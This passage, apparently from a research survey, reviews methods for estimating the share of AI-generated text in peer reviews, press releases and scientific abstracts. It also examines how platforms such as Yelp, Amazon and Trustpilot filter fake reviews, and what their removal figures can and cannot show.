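To check the method, the researchers set aside human and generated reviews, combined them into mixtures with between 0% and 25% generated reviews, and ran the estimator on each mixture. It was never off by more than 2.4 percentage points, even on reviews from conferences it had not learned from. The best document classifier they tried was off by up to 11.2 points on those unfamiliar conferences.

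In further tests of lighter AI use, the estimate barely rose when ChatGPT only corrected the spelling and grammar of human reviews. When ChatGPT expanded bullet points into full reviews, the estimator recovered roughly the right share. So α includes AI-generated and heavily AI-assisted text, but mostly excludes proofreading.

On real reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences in the last round before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the next. For EMNLP, a conference on language technology, it was 16.9%. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant rise.

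However, the machine-written part of each test mixture came from the same kind of prompting as Q, and real reviewers may use other models and prompts. This can change the estimate a lot. In the example above, if models really used "meticulous" in 10 of 1,000 sentences instead of 20, the estimate would be 33% instead of 16%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated shares of 35% and 18%, and attributes the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

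Liang (2026) reports in the doctoral dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that the peer-review estimator stayed accurate when the test reviews came from a different prompt. This suggests that small changes in wording have little effect on its accuracy, but what a small firm asks a model to do may differ more from what researchers ask.

### Press releases, job postings and the United Nations

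Liang and others then applied the estimator outside academia, in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (2025). The data run from January 2022 to September 2024 and include consumer complaints and the three kinds of text below.

| Kind of text | Documents | Estimated share of AI text by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | About 24% on Newswire, a distribution service |
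| Job postings on LinkedIn | 304.3 million | About 10% at small firms, and up to 15% at young ones |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | About 14% |

These figures are shares of the text and can't be converted into shares of documents. The Newswire figure would be the same whether a model had written all of one press release in four or a quarter of nearly every release.

Some of each figure is probably error. On mixtures made from press releases older than ChatGPT, the estimator was off by less than 3.3 percentage points. Scientific abstracts provide a false-positive baseline. Liang, Zhang and colleagues got estimates of 2.4% to 3.4% in four fields and journal groups for November 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on the last day of that month. Subtracting a baseline of that size would still leave more than 20% on Newswire, but it would remove about a quarter to a third of the figure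 for small firms' job postings.

### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, use a method that needs no machine-written samples, so they don't have to guess how people prompt models. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

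"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. For each word, it used the trend from 2021 to 2022 to project the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain the word, then compared that projection with the actual share. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected. If language models caused all of that excess, they were used on at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

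This is only a minimum because many abstracts that went through a model don't contain the word, and some of those that do would have contained it anyway. The minimum is hardly informative for a rare word. "Meticulous" in the earlier example has an excess of 3 in 1,000 sentences, so the minimum share written by models is 0.3%, while the mixture estimate is 16%. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "notably" and "insights", gave 13.4. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

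New subjects also bring new words, which the method could mistake for the work of a model. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted the excess words by hand into content and style. Nearly all those from the COVID years were content words, such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all those from 2024 were style words. Words from a review site that had just begun to list dentists would need the same sorting.

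Holzwarth and colleagues turned the minimum into an estimate. If the expected frequency of a word, or of a set of words, is e and the observed frequency is o, then:

> share of AI text ≥ (o − e) / (1 − e)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied, against an expected 33%. Dividing the excess of 17 points by the 67% of abstracts that would have lacked the word without AI gives a minimum of 25% for the share of AI text. With a large enough set of words, nearly every text that a model has worked on contains at least one of them, so the minimum comes close to the true share. By this method, 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025 were AI text. For full papers, the figure reached 89% in December 2025.

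That last number includes any paper that a model worked on, even in part, so longer texts inflate the number. The estimate was 54% for whole Methods sections but 32% for random 255-word passages from those sections. A site of long articles would therefore score higher than a site of short reviews, even if models wrote the same share of the sentences on both.

The estimate also depends heavily on what people would have written without AI. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries, they used a fixed set of 251 words. The share of papers containing none of these words fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025, so they estimated that 68% of papers in 2025 were AI text. But if authors had started using some of the words themselves, so that only 10% of papers written without AI contained none of them, the same data would give an estimate of 50%.

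### When people and models change their vocabulary

It is hard to know how far people have picked up the models' favourite words. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that "delve" became about 16 times as common in academic papers between 2022 and 2024, but could not tell whether models had generated the text, models had edited it, or people had adopted the style. Both Kobak and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues expect imitation to have a smaller and slower effect than direct use of models. A sixteenfold rise in two years is hard to attribute to imitation alone, but by 2026 people have had four years to absorb the style, which weakens the assumption that imitation matters less.

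People can also drop a word once they learn that it gives them away. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of 1.3 million scientific preprints. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named "delve", "intricate", "realm" and a few other words as signs of ChatGPT, and these words began to decline that April. "Significant", which fewer people had noticed, kept rising. Writers can also easily ask a model to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta tried this with four of them, the words became rarer in the output but did not disappear.

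Newer models could also have caused the decline. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta object that OpenAI released that model in May, after the decline had begun. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, favours newer models as the explanation over a longer period. Only some of the known giveaways became less common between 2024 and 2026, whereas authors deliberately removing them would presumably have removed them all. The two accounts cover different periods, and both may be correct.

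Whatever the cause, far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in preprint abstracts between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight previous three-year windows, according to *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026).

With an old Q, such a decline in marker words will look like a decline in AI text, much as document detectors lose sensitivity when new models appear. Researchers can generate new samples, and they can also use features that nobody is trying to hide. Geng and Trotta recommend common words, including "is" and "are", which models use less than people do and which have kept getting rarer. In the CHI papers, word choice became denser and vocabulary wider, and neither trend reversed when the marker words became less common.

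### The plateau of 2024

In the study of press releases, job postings and UN texts, the estimated shares rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and levelled off from about late 2023. Perhaps everyone who wanted to use a model for this kind of writing was already doing so. Or people may have kept adopting models while the models' writing became harder to tell from human writing.

The estimator alone can't distinguish a change in the share of AI text from a change in how models write. Newer models use words like "meticulous" less, which can hide a rise in AI text, as it can with an ageing detector. A researcher still using the old Q, the word frequencies measured from earlier models, would then report no change.

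Other results from the same period make it unlikely that the method had stopped working. Liang, Zhang and colleagues ran it on abstracts and introductions from 1.1 million scientific papers and found a steady rise up to September 2024, when the estimate for computer-science abstracts was 22.5%. If the method could no longer detect text from newer models, this curve should have flattened too, unless scientists were adopting models fast enough to offset the missed text. They may have been, since they started from a lower level than the companies on Newswire.

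Later evidence comes mostly from academic writing, and all of it shows the share rising. The biomedical estimates from Holzwarth and colleagues rose throughout 2025. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies the original excess-vocabulary method to engineering abstracts and estimates the share at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) ran the mixture estimator on individual peer reviews. At the latest ICLR conference they studied, 26.65% of reviews had an estimated AI share above 15%, almost double the figure from a year before. They built Q from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed reviews written with Claude or Gemini.

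The nearest later evidence on press releases is from the US Congress, where Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted em dashes placed between words without spaces, a habit associated with chatbots, in 146,239 releases by members' offices. Their frequency hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, then nearly doubled in 2025, from 0.116 to 0.217 per 1,000 characters. It rose almost as much in the 224 offices with releases in every year, so new members don't explain the increase, though new staff might. The data failed one of the checks Czuma set in advance, and he treats the result as exploratory.

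The frequency of one punctuation mark is also a crude measure, because a new model that uses more dashes could produce the same jump without any new users. Still, a sharp rise in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI use in press releases had reached its limit by the end of 2023. Nobody has established how much of the plateau on Newswire came from AI text becoming harder to detect, but the 24% figure is for 2024 and is more likely too low than too high for 2026.

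## What review platforms' filters reveal

A review site can use an account's history as well as the review's text to decide which reviews to hide or delete. Most sites don't disclose those decisions, but Yelp, a US site for reviews of local businesses, moves suspicious reviews to a separate list that anyone can read, so outsiders can compare what it filtered with what it kept.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the reviews of Boston restaurants that Yelp had filtered. Yelp had filtered roughly 16% of reviews, and that share had grown significantly over time. Filtered reviews tended to be more extreme than the others, in both directions. They were more common when a restaurant had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and less common at chains, which gain less from Yelp. Restaurants facing more competition had more unfavourable filtered reviews, which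 suggests that some of their rivals were writing them.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if most filtered reviews were fake, since they cluster where businesses gain from faking them. But a filter that removed reviews just because the reviewer was new could produce part of the pattern if little-known restaurants attract more first-time reviewers. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and the data from those businesses supported the main results.

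### From filtered reviews to fake ones

Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so 16% is not the share of fake reviews. The formula for a detector's flag rate applies here too. If a share f of all submitted reviews is fake, and the filter wrongly catches a share a0 of the honest reviews and misses a share a1 of the fake ones, then:

> filtered share = a0 + (1 − a0 − a1) × f

Here a0 is the false-positive rate and 1 − a1 is the sensitivity. There is no equivalent of the pre-ChatGPT control, because researchers have no set of reviews that they know to be honest and that Yelp's filter has judged. Without a0 and a1, a filtered share of 16% fits very different amounts of faking:

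| Honest reviews wrongly filtered (a0) | Fake reviews missed (a1) | Share of reviews that are fake (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% |
| 2% | 60% | 37% |

Comparisons between restaurants are safer. If 15% of reviews at independent restaurants and 5% at chains are fake, the error rates in the middle row give filtered shares of 17.5% and 12.5%. The gap shrinks from ten points to five, but independents still come out higher. The order holds as long as a0 and a1 add up to less than 100%, which means that the filter catches a larger share of fake reviews than of honest ones.

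It also requires the filter to have the same error rates for both groups, and language models could change that. Suppose the independents start writing their fakes with a chatbot, and the filter now misses 90% of them instead of 40%. Their filtered share falls to 10%, below the chains' 12.5%, although they still fake three times as much. If the filter treats chatbot prose as suspicious, it will also hide more sincere reviews from customers who use chatbots, and a business with many such customers will look dishonest. Comparisons between years need the same assumption, so a filtered share from 2026 is hard to compare with one from before ChatGPT.

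### What Yelp's filter responds to

How much chatbots help fakers get past a filter depends on which clues the filter uses. Yelp keeps its algorithm secret. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues tried to work out how it operates from about 64,000 Chicago hotel and restaurant reviews, 14% of which Yelp had filtered.

Ott and others had earlier paid 400 online workers a dollar each to invent a glowing hotel review, and a classifier could distinguish these fakes from TripAdvisor reviews by their wording with about 90% accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues began by reproducing that result, then tried the same method on Yelp, using equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews so that guessing would score 50%.

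| Fakes used for training | Fakes used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Staged | 89% |
| Filtered by Yelp | Filtered by Yelp | 68% |
| Staged | Filtered by Yelp | 53% to 55% |

In the last row, the classifier found only about a third of the filtered reviews, compared with about 90% of the staged ones. This gap is a serious problem for the early estimates by Ott, Cardie and Hancock, which relied on staged fakes. If most of the reviews Yelp filtered are in fact fake, a researcher who assumes a sensitivity of 90% when it is about a third will report less than half of the true amount.

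The staged fakes were easy to spot because their vocabulary differed greatly from that of honest reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the workers who wrote them knew little about the hotels and had no reason to try hard. Yelp's filtered reviews used mostly the same words as unfiltered ones, though they overused a few, such as "nice", "deal" and "comfort".

Reviewers' behaviour was much more informative. A classifier reached about 86% accuracy using five measures of it: how many reviews someone posted in a day, how many were positive, how long they were, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how similar their reviews were to each other. Three-quarters of the people with filtered reviews had posted at least six in one day, while 90% of the other reviewers had never posted more than three.

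Mukherjee and colleagues took this as a sign that Yelp's labels are mostly right, but the argument is partly circular. If Yelp hides reviews by anyone who posts six in a day, a classifier that counts reviews per day will match Yelp's labels whether or not those reviews are fake. The result is therefore better evidence of what the filter responds to than of how accurate it is.

Short reviews and repetitive ones mattered most of the five habits, since accuracy fell furthest when the researchers left either out. A chatbot also removes these two most easily, because it can write fifty long, varied reviews of a plumber at almost no cost, but posting all fifty on the same afternoon would still look just as odd. A filter that relies mainly on timing and accounts should therefore hold up better than one that relies on length and repetition, but outsiders don't know how Yelp or other sites now weigh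 these clues.

### Watching sellers buy reviews

A better test of a filter starts with businesses known to be buying fakes. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (working paper 2021, journal version 2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day there were about 23 such groups, with some 16,000 members each. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews, and the researchers then tracked those products on Amazon.

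The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase". About 15% of the products also came with a commission, on average $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers with a history of reviews, asked them to wait about ten days before posting, and encouraged long reviews with photos.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. This doesn't show what share of the fake reviews Amazon caught, because the researchers knew which products had bought reviews but not which reviews were bought. If half of a product's reviews were fake, a 43% deletion rate could mean that Amazon caught most of them, but if nearly all were fake, it missed more than half. The data also exclude reviews that Amazon blocked before publication.

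The deletions seem to have been well targeted. Deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, against 4.24 for those that stayed, and they were longer and had more photos, as the sellers had requested. On Yelp, however, Luca and Zervas found that long reviews were less likely to be filtered, so length is not a reliable clue across sites. The purchase label didn't help identify the deleted reviews either, since 98% of them carried it, compared with 96% of the rest. This is a problem for methods that treat verified reviews as honest, including Lerman, Rigbi and Dover's comparison on Trustpilot, although the two sites verify reviews differently.

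Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers had finished before Amazon reacted. In the meantime, their products received nearly twice as many reviews a week and sold more. After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many buyers felt misled.

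He et al. saw nobody buying bad reviews of competitors, although Luca and Zervas had found signs of this on Yelp. Cost may explain the difference. A Yelp review doesn't require a purchase, but a seller who attacks a rival with a verified review on Amazon has to pay the full price of the rival's product. Any sales the rival loses may also go to many other sellers.

Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, also entered the same trade, posing as buyers, and obtained lists of about 1,600 products from the agents who recruit reviewers for sellers. Amazon had delisted only 0.1% of the products, and new reviews soon replaced the ones it removed. The reviewers they surveyed said they spaced out their paid reviews, searched for the product as an ordinary shopper would, and added some negative reviews to look normal. These tactics are all meant to get past filters based on behaviour, and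 none of them requires a language model.

Overlap among reviewers is harder to hide, because sellers who buy reviews all recruit from the same limited pool, whereas a product's honest reviews come from a few of Amazon's millions of customers. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) linked any two products that shared a reviewer and found that products with bought reviews were tightly clustered. They then trained classifiers to tell these products from about 2,700 competing products whose sellers they had never seen buying reviews.

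| Information used | Buyers of fake reviews caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Words of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Everything, including ratings, timing and images | 83% | 12% |

Classifiers that used the reviews' wording did better than the results of Mukherjee et al. might suggest, perhaps because each one judged all of a product's reviews together. But sellers can easily change the wording, especially with a chatbot, whereas to break up the reviewer network they would have to find new reviewers with established accounts. He et al. also object to the common practice of training detectors on reviews that a platform has filtered, because such a detector can't learn to recognise the fakes that the filter misses.

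Both Amazon studies use data from before ChatGPT, but the trade in reviews has continued. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still using Facebook to recruit reviewers for Amazon and Google, as well as specialised websites that coordinate people or bots.

### What the platforms' own totals show

Trustpilot (2026) reports that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up 73% from the 4.5 million that TechInformed, a technology news site, gives as the company's figure for 2024. The 2025 total covers reviews that Trustpilot judged to be fake, whether people or machines wrote them, so it is not a count of AI text, although the company's headline links it to AI.

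Removals can also rise without people faking more reviews. In the table below, a hypothetical site's filter starts by catching 70% of fake reviews and wrongly removing 1% of honest ones. Each of the other rows changes one thing and leads to about 113,000 removals.

| | Reviews submitted | Fake share of submissions | Reviews removed | Fake share of visible reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 10% | 79,000 | 3.3% |
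| More faking | 1,000,000 | 15% | 113,500 | 5.1% |
| Stricter filter (catches 95% of fakes and removes 2% of honest reviews) | 1,000,000 | 10% | 113,000 | 0.6% |
| More reviews of every kind | 1,440,000 | 10% | 113,760 | 3.3% |

For someone choosing a plumber, the visible reviews have become less trustworthy if faking has increased, but much more trustworthy if the filter has become stricter. The stricter filter also removes twice as many honest reviews.

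Amazon filtered reviews more strictly in March 2020, deleting far more than usual for the products that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio were tracking. The purge concentrated on particular reviewers. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time gained hardly any reviews from it, unlike sellers who recruited at other times. Someone who saw only that month's deletion count might have concluded that faking had surged.

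Dividing removals by submissions shows whether removals rose only because the site received more reviews. According to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, a copy of the company's press release, people posted 61 million reviews on Trustpilot in 2024. The 4.5 million removals were therefore about 7% of the total, whether or not the 61 million include them. For 2025, NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) gives the share as more than one in ten, which means Trustpilot received fewer than 78 million reviews. At the 2024 rate, it would have removed at most about 5.8 million of them. More submissions can therefore explain less than half of the increase, and the rest must come from more faking, a stricter filter or both, which the published totals can't distinguish.

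The stricter filter is plausibly part of the answer, because Trustpilot has been automating removals. Its software made 90% of them in 2024, and automatic removals rose 53% from 2023. Total removals grew by less. Lerman and colleagues cite an earlier Trustpilot report in which software found about 82% of the fakes. If that was the share in 2023, total removals grew by only about 40%, and some of the automatic ones replaced work staff had done.

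Figures from different sites are even harder to compare. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an outside analysis of 2.7 million reviews. That 1.95% measures something different from Trustpilot's share of over 10%. Outsiders can detect a removal from Google Maps only if the review was published first, so the figure leaves out everything that Google blocked before publication. It may also include reviews that their own writers deleted. Seven days is also a short window, since the median deleted review on Amazon had been up for 53 days.

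The same analysis shows how outsiders can check whether a site enforces a particular rule. Google had introduced a rule in April 2026 aimed at reviews that name staff, yet these reviews disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others. Either Google was hardly enforcing the rule on published reviews, or it was blocking the offending ones before publication.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. Each entry records the grounds for one decision and whether the platform used automated tools. Researchers can therefore follow removals over time without waiting for a company's annual total. However, the entries don't include the removed text, so researchers can't run an AI detector on it. The database also lacks a count of submissions,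 which they would need to calculate a removal rate.

### Seeing only the reviews that survive

Researchers who download reviews from a website get only those that passed its filter. These reviews show what customers read, but they can misrepresent what people submit. Suppose fakers submit 1,000 reviews written by a chatbot and 1,000 written by people. If the filter catches 90% of the chatbot reviews, because they arrive in bulk from new accounts, and 50% of the human-written ones, then 100 chatbot reviews and 500 human-written ones remain. Half of the submitted fakes were AI-generated, but only a sixth of the visible ones are. If the two catch rates were swapped, the visible share would be five-sixths.

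Filters can similarly distort the tone of the remaining reviews. Lerman and colleagues studied what happens on Trustpilot when OpenAI releases a new model, using reviews that Trustpilot had already moderated. They warn that Trustpilot may be better at removing reviews in which firms praise themselves than reviews in which they attack rivals. If so, the remaining reviews would make fakers seem more interested in attacking rivals than they are.

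Slow deletion can even create a false trend. If 10% of each month's reviews are fake and the site removes half of those after about two months, a researcher who downloads everything today will find 10% fakes among the newest reviews and about 5% among last year's. Faking would seem to have doubled, although it has not changed. Researchers can avoid this by downloading reviews soon after they appear and keeping copies, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio did every day, or by comparing only reviews that had been up equally long when downloaded.

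Some of the fake reviews that survive are obvious. The British consumer organisation Which? checked what else the fake reviewers it had identified had posted. One had given five stars to a business that already carried a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. The business still had a rating of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Two other accounts had posted the same French review within two days of each other, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

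## Using incentives to infer hidden AI use

Fake reviews change a firm's ratings even when nobody can tell them from honest ones. If some firms gain much more from faking than others, their ratings should differ in a predictable direction, and researchers can look for that difference without reading the reviews. Economists have studied other kinds of cheating this way. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, cite work that inferred match fixing in sumo from the results of bouts that mattered to one of the wrestlers, and illegal arms sales from how weapons makers' share prices moved with the intensity of conflicts.

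### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, whereas Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A hotelier who wanted to fake an Expedia review had to pay for a room and leave a credit card record. In October 2011, they collected the ratings of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized US cities that had reviews on both sites.

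The overall averages are weak evidence of faking, because the two sites may attract different people. At the average hotel, 25% of TripAdvisor reviews gave one or two stars, compared with 15% on Expedia, and 31% gave five stars, compared with 44% on Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the sites for each hotel and looked at which hotels had the widest gaps. Suppose a hotel next door to a rival gets 28% bad reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia, while an isolated hotel gets 24% and 14%. The gaps are 13 and 10 points. The extra 3 points are the estimated effect of having a rival next door, since a general difference in taste between the two sites' users would affect both hotels equally.

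To predict who would fake most, they built a model of two competing hotels. The amount of fake self-praise that maximises a hotel's profit is:

> optimal faking = p / (2δt)

Here p is the price of a room, δ is the damage if the hotel gets caught, and t is how strongly guests prefer one hotel to the other for reasons other than quality. Doubling the damage halves the faking, and the same formula applies to fake attacks on the rival, with its own value for the damage. Mayzlin and colleagues argue that the damage is greater for a company that owns many hotels, because a fake review helps only one of them but a scandal can hurt them all. For example, after an executive at the Clare Inn, an Irish hotel, was found to have solicited good reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

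The estimates below come from a regression that also accounts for each hotel's city, age, class and type of location. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic of the hotel | Change in the gap for one- and two-star reviews (points) | Change in the gap for five-star reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Has another hotel within 0.5 km | +3.0 | (−1.2) |
| Has an independent hotel within 0.5 km | (+1.7) | (−0.5) |
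| Has a hotel with a multi-hotel owner within 0.5 km | −2.5 | (−0.4) |
| Is independent | (+1.4) | +2.4 |
| Has a multi-hotel owner | (−0.1) | −3.1 |

Good reviews depended on the hotel itself and bad reviews on its neighbours, as we would expect if hoteliers praise their own hotels and attack the one next door. For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, an independent hotel with a small owner would have about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next to an independent rival with a small owner would have about six more bad reviews than an isolated hotel.

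Treating these extra reviews as fake assumes that TripAdvisor and Expedia users feel the same way about a hotel's ownership and its neighbours. This is easier to believe for the neighbours, because few guests would mark down a hotel for being next door to one owned by a small company, and it would be odd if only TripAdvisor's users did. But TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more. Accounting for the hotels' other characteristics roughly halved both five-star estimates, so unmeasured ones might shrink them further. Once the researchers also allowed for different tastes in the ten largest hotel brands, the effect of independence fell to 0.8 points and was no longer significant. The evidence for attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for self-praise.

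The method also can't measure how many reviews are fake overall. If every hotel bought ten fake reviews, regardless of its owner or neighbors, the estimates would all be zero.

### Trustpilot before and after OpenAI's announcements

In 2026, Lerman and colleagues, including Dover, applied the same reasoning to AI, using changes over time instead of differences between hotels. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. On ten dates in that period, OpenAI released a new model, cut the price of its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models), or did both. If fakers use these models, they should post more or different reviews just after those dates.

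Unverified reviews, which make up 40% of the total, are easier to fake and should react more. Verified reviews serve as the control. Comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one over the same period is called difference-in-differences. For each date, Lerman and colleagues compared the seven days before with the seven days after and left out the day itself. These windows contain 2.8 million reviews. The regression is:

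> Y(c,v,t) = α(c) + γ(week of t) + β₁ × Unverified(v) + β₂ × After(t) + β₃ × Unverified(v) × After(t) + ε(c,v,t)

Y is an outcome, such as the average rating, for company c and verification status v on day t. "Unverified" is 1 for unverified reviews and 0 for verified ones, and "After" is 1 after the announcement and 0 before it. The α terms account for lasting differences between companies, the γ terms account for whatever affects all reviews in a given week, and ε is the remaining error. β₁ is the usual difference between unverified and verified reviews, β₂ is the change in verified reviews, and β₃, the result of interest, is the extra change in unverified reviews. If the one-star share rose from 40.0% to 40.6% among unverified reviews and from 13.0% to 13.2% among verified ones, β₃ would be 0.4 points.

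The table gives the estimates of β₃, again with brackets around those that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | All ten dates | Releases only (4 dates) | Price cuts only (4 dates) | Both at once (2 dates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (stars) | −0.017 | −0.032 | (−0.005) | (−0.011) |
| One-star share (points) | +0.34 | +0.70 | (−0.02) | (+0.20) |
| Five-star share (points) | −0.46 | −0.86 | (−0.16) | (−0.34) |

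Unverified reviews became slightly more negative after the announcements, and the new models seem to account for most of the change. The effect was largest three to five days later and then faded. Before the announcements, the ratings of the two groups moved in parallel, which difference-in-differences requires. The estimates for releases and price cuts differ by more than their standard errors easily explain, but the estimates for the two mixed dates are too imprecise to distinguish from either. One of the models released on those dates, text-embedding-3-small, turns text into numbers and can't write reviews.

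Lerman and colleagues also looked for bursts, or days when one company received at least 20 reviews of the same kind. Across all ten dates, the evidence for more bursts of unverified reviews was marginal. After releases, days with 20 to 99 unverified reviews became more common by 0.011 percentage points relative to verified ones, or about one more such day in 9,000. That result is fragile because on three of the four release dates, unverified and verified reviews were already diverging on this measure before the release. The exception was 18 December 2024, when OpenAI released a model for live conversation. That date also had by far the largest estimate, but the week after it ended on Christmas Day.

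The estimated effect on ratings also varied with company size. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.035 stars for the quarter of companies with the fewest reviews and by 0.022 for the quarter with the most, though only the latter was significant at the 5% level. The two middle quarters showed no significant change. Lerman and colleagues suggest that attackers pick small firms because a few bad reviews can ruin their rating, and large firms because even a small share of their customers is worth winning. However, the estimates for the two smallest quarters differ by less than their margin of error, and the one-star share did not rise significantly in any quarter, so the pattern only weakly supports this explanation.

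### How many reviews would explain the change

Suppose the one-star share rose only because people added one-star reviews. Let s be the earlier one-star share of n unverified reviews, d the rise, and k the number of added reviews. Then:

> (s × n + k) / (n + k) = s + d, so k / n = d / (1 − s − d)

The paper gives an earlier one-star share of 26.4%, and the rise is 0.34 points. Producing that rise would take extra one-star reviews equal to 0.0034 / (1 − 0.264 − 0.0034), or 0.46%, of the existing unverified reviews, which is fewer than five per 1,000. The 26.4% covers verified and unverified reviews together. The share among unverified reviews is higher, perhaps 40%, but using that figure raises the result only to 0.57%. For the four release dates alone, the result is about 1%.

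In the ten weeks after the announcements, 0.46% of the unverified reviews would be roughly 2,600 reviews. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the regression gives a company with one review on a given day the same weight as a company with a hundred.

If added reviews caused the rise, 0.46% is a minimum, because any added reviews with more stars would lower the one-star share. If only 60% of the added reviews gave one star, the same rise would require about 1% more reviews.

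An addition this small would be very hard to detect in other ways. Lerman and colleagues found no reliable change in the number of reviews, but the average company received only 0.176 reviews of each kind per day. An increase of 0.46% would add less than 0.001 to that, while the standard error was 0.004. They also found no change in length, but if the added reviews were 100 words each, they would raise the average of 48 words by only about a quarter of a word, roughly the size of the standard error. To measure how alike a company's reviews were, they converted each text into numbers representing its meaning and calculated its distance from the company's average. Chatbot reviews might be more alike, but one in 200 would barely affect this measure. We would therefore expect these null results whether or not people had added a few AI-generated reviews.

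The 0.46% is a response to an announcement, so it doesn't measure how common AI text is. Suppose AI text rises from 1% to 1.5% of unverified reviews on one site and from 30% to 30.5% on another. If the added reviews have the same effect on ratings, both sites would produce about the same estimate. People who used a chatbot as much before the release as after it wouldn't affect the estimate. Adding up the ten responses wouldn't give the prevalence either, because each faded within about a week.

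Lerman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity because it leaves out AI reviews that were unaffected by the announcements and those that Trustpilot removed. The estimate is a lower bound only if AI caused the change.

### AI in verified reviews

Verified reviews are a good control only if the announcements affect them much less. FTC staff consider both open review systems and those limited to verified buyers vulnerable to fakes, though fakes may be harder to deter on open ones. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label is a poor guide to whether a review is AI text. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that 93% of the reviews his company's detector flagged carried the label. But nearly all reviews on those pages may carry it, so this doesn't show how many verified Trustpilot reviews are AI text.

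If AI made verified and unverified reviews more negative by the same amount, the subtraction would remove the effect. If it made verified reviews more positive, unverified ones would look worse by comparison even if nobody had attacked a rival. The data offer little support for this second case, because verified ratings rose by only 0.0045 stars across the ten dates, which was not statistically significant.

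A firm's choices also affect which reviews end up in each group. According to Which?'s *Did travel companies pay their way to better ratings on Trustpilot?*, in 2020 Trustpilot labelled a review "verified" if a company's system had automatically invited the customer to write it, but just "invited" if the company had sent the invitation by hand. Trustpilot said invitations tend to draw out satisfied customers. In April 2020, when the pandemic had closed the properties of Sykes Holiday Cottages, 60% of the 5,698 invitations it sent by hand led to five-star reviews. Only 20 of its 718 uninvited reviews gave five stars.

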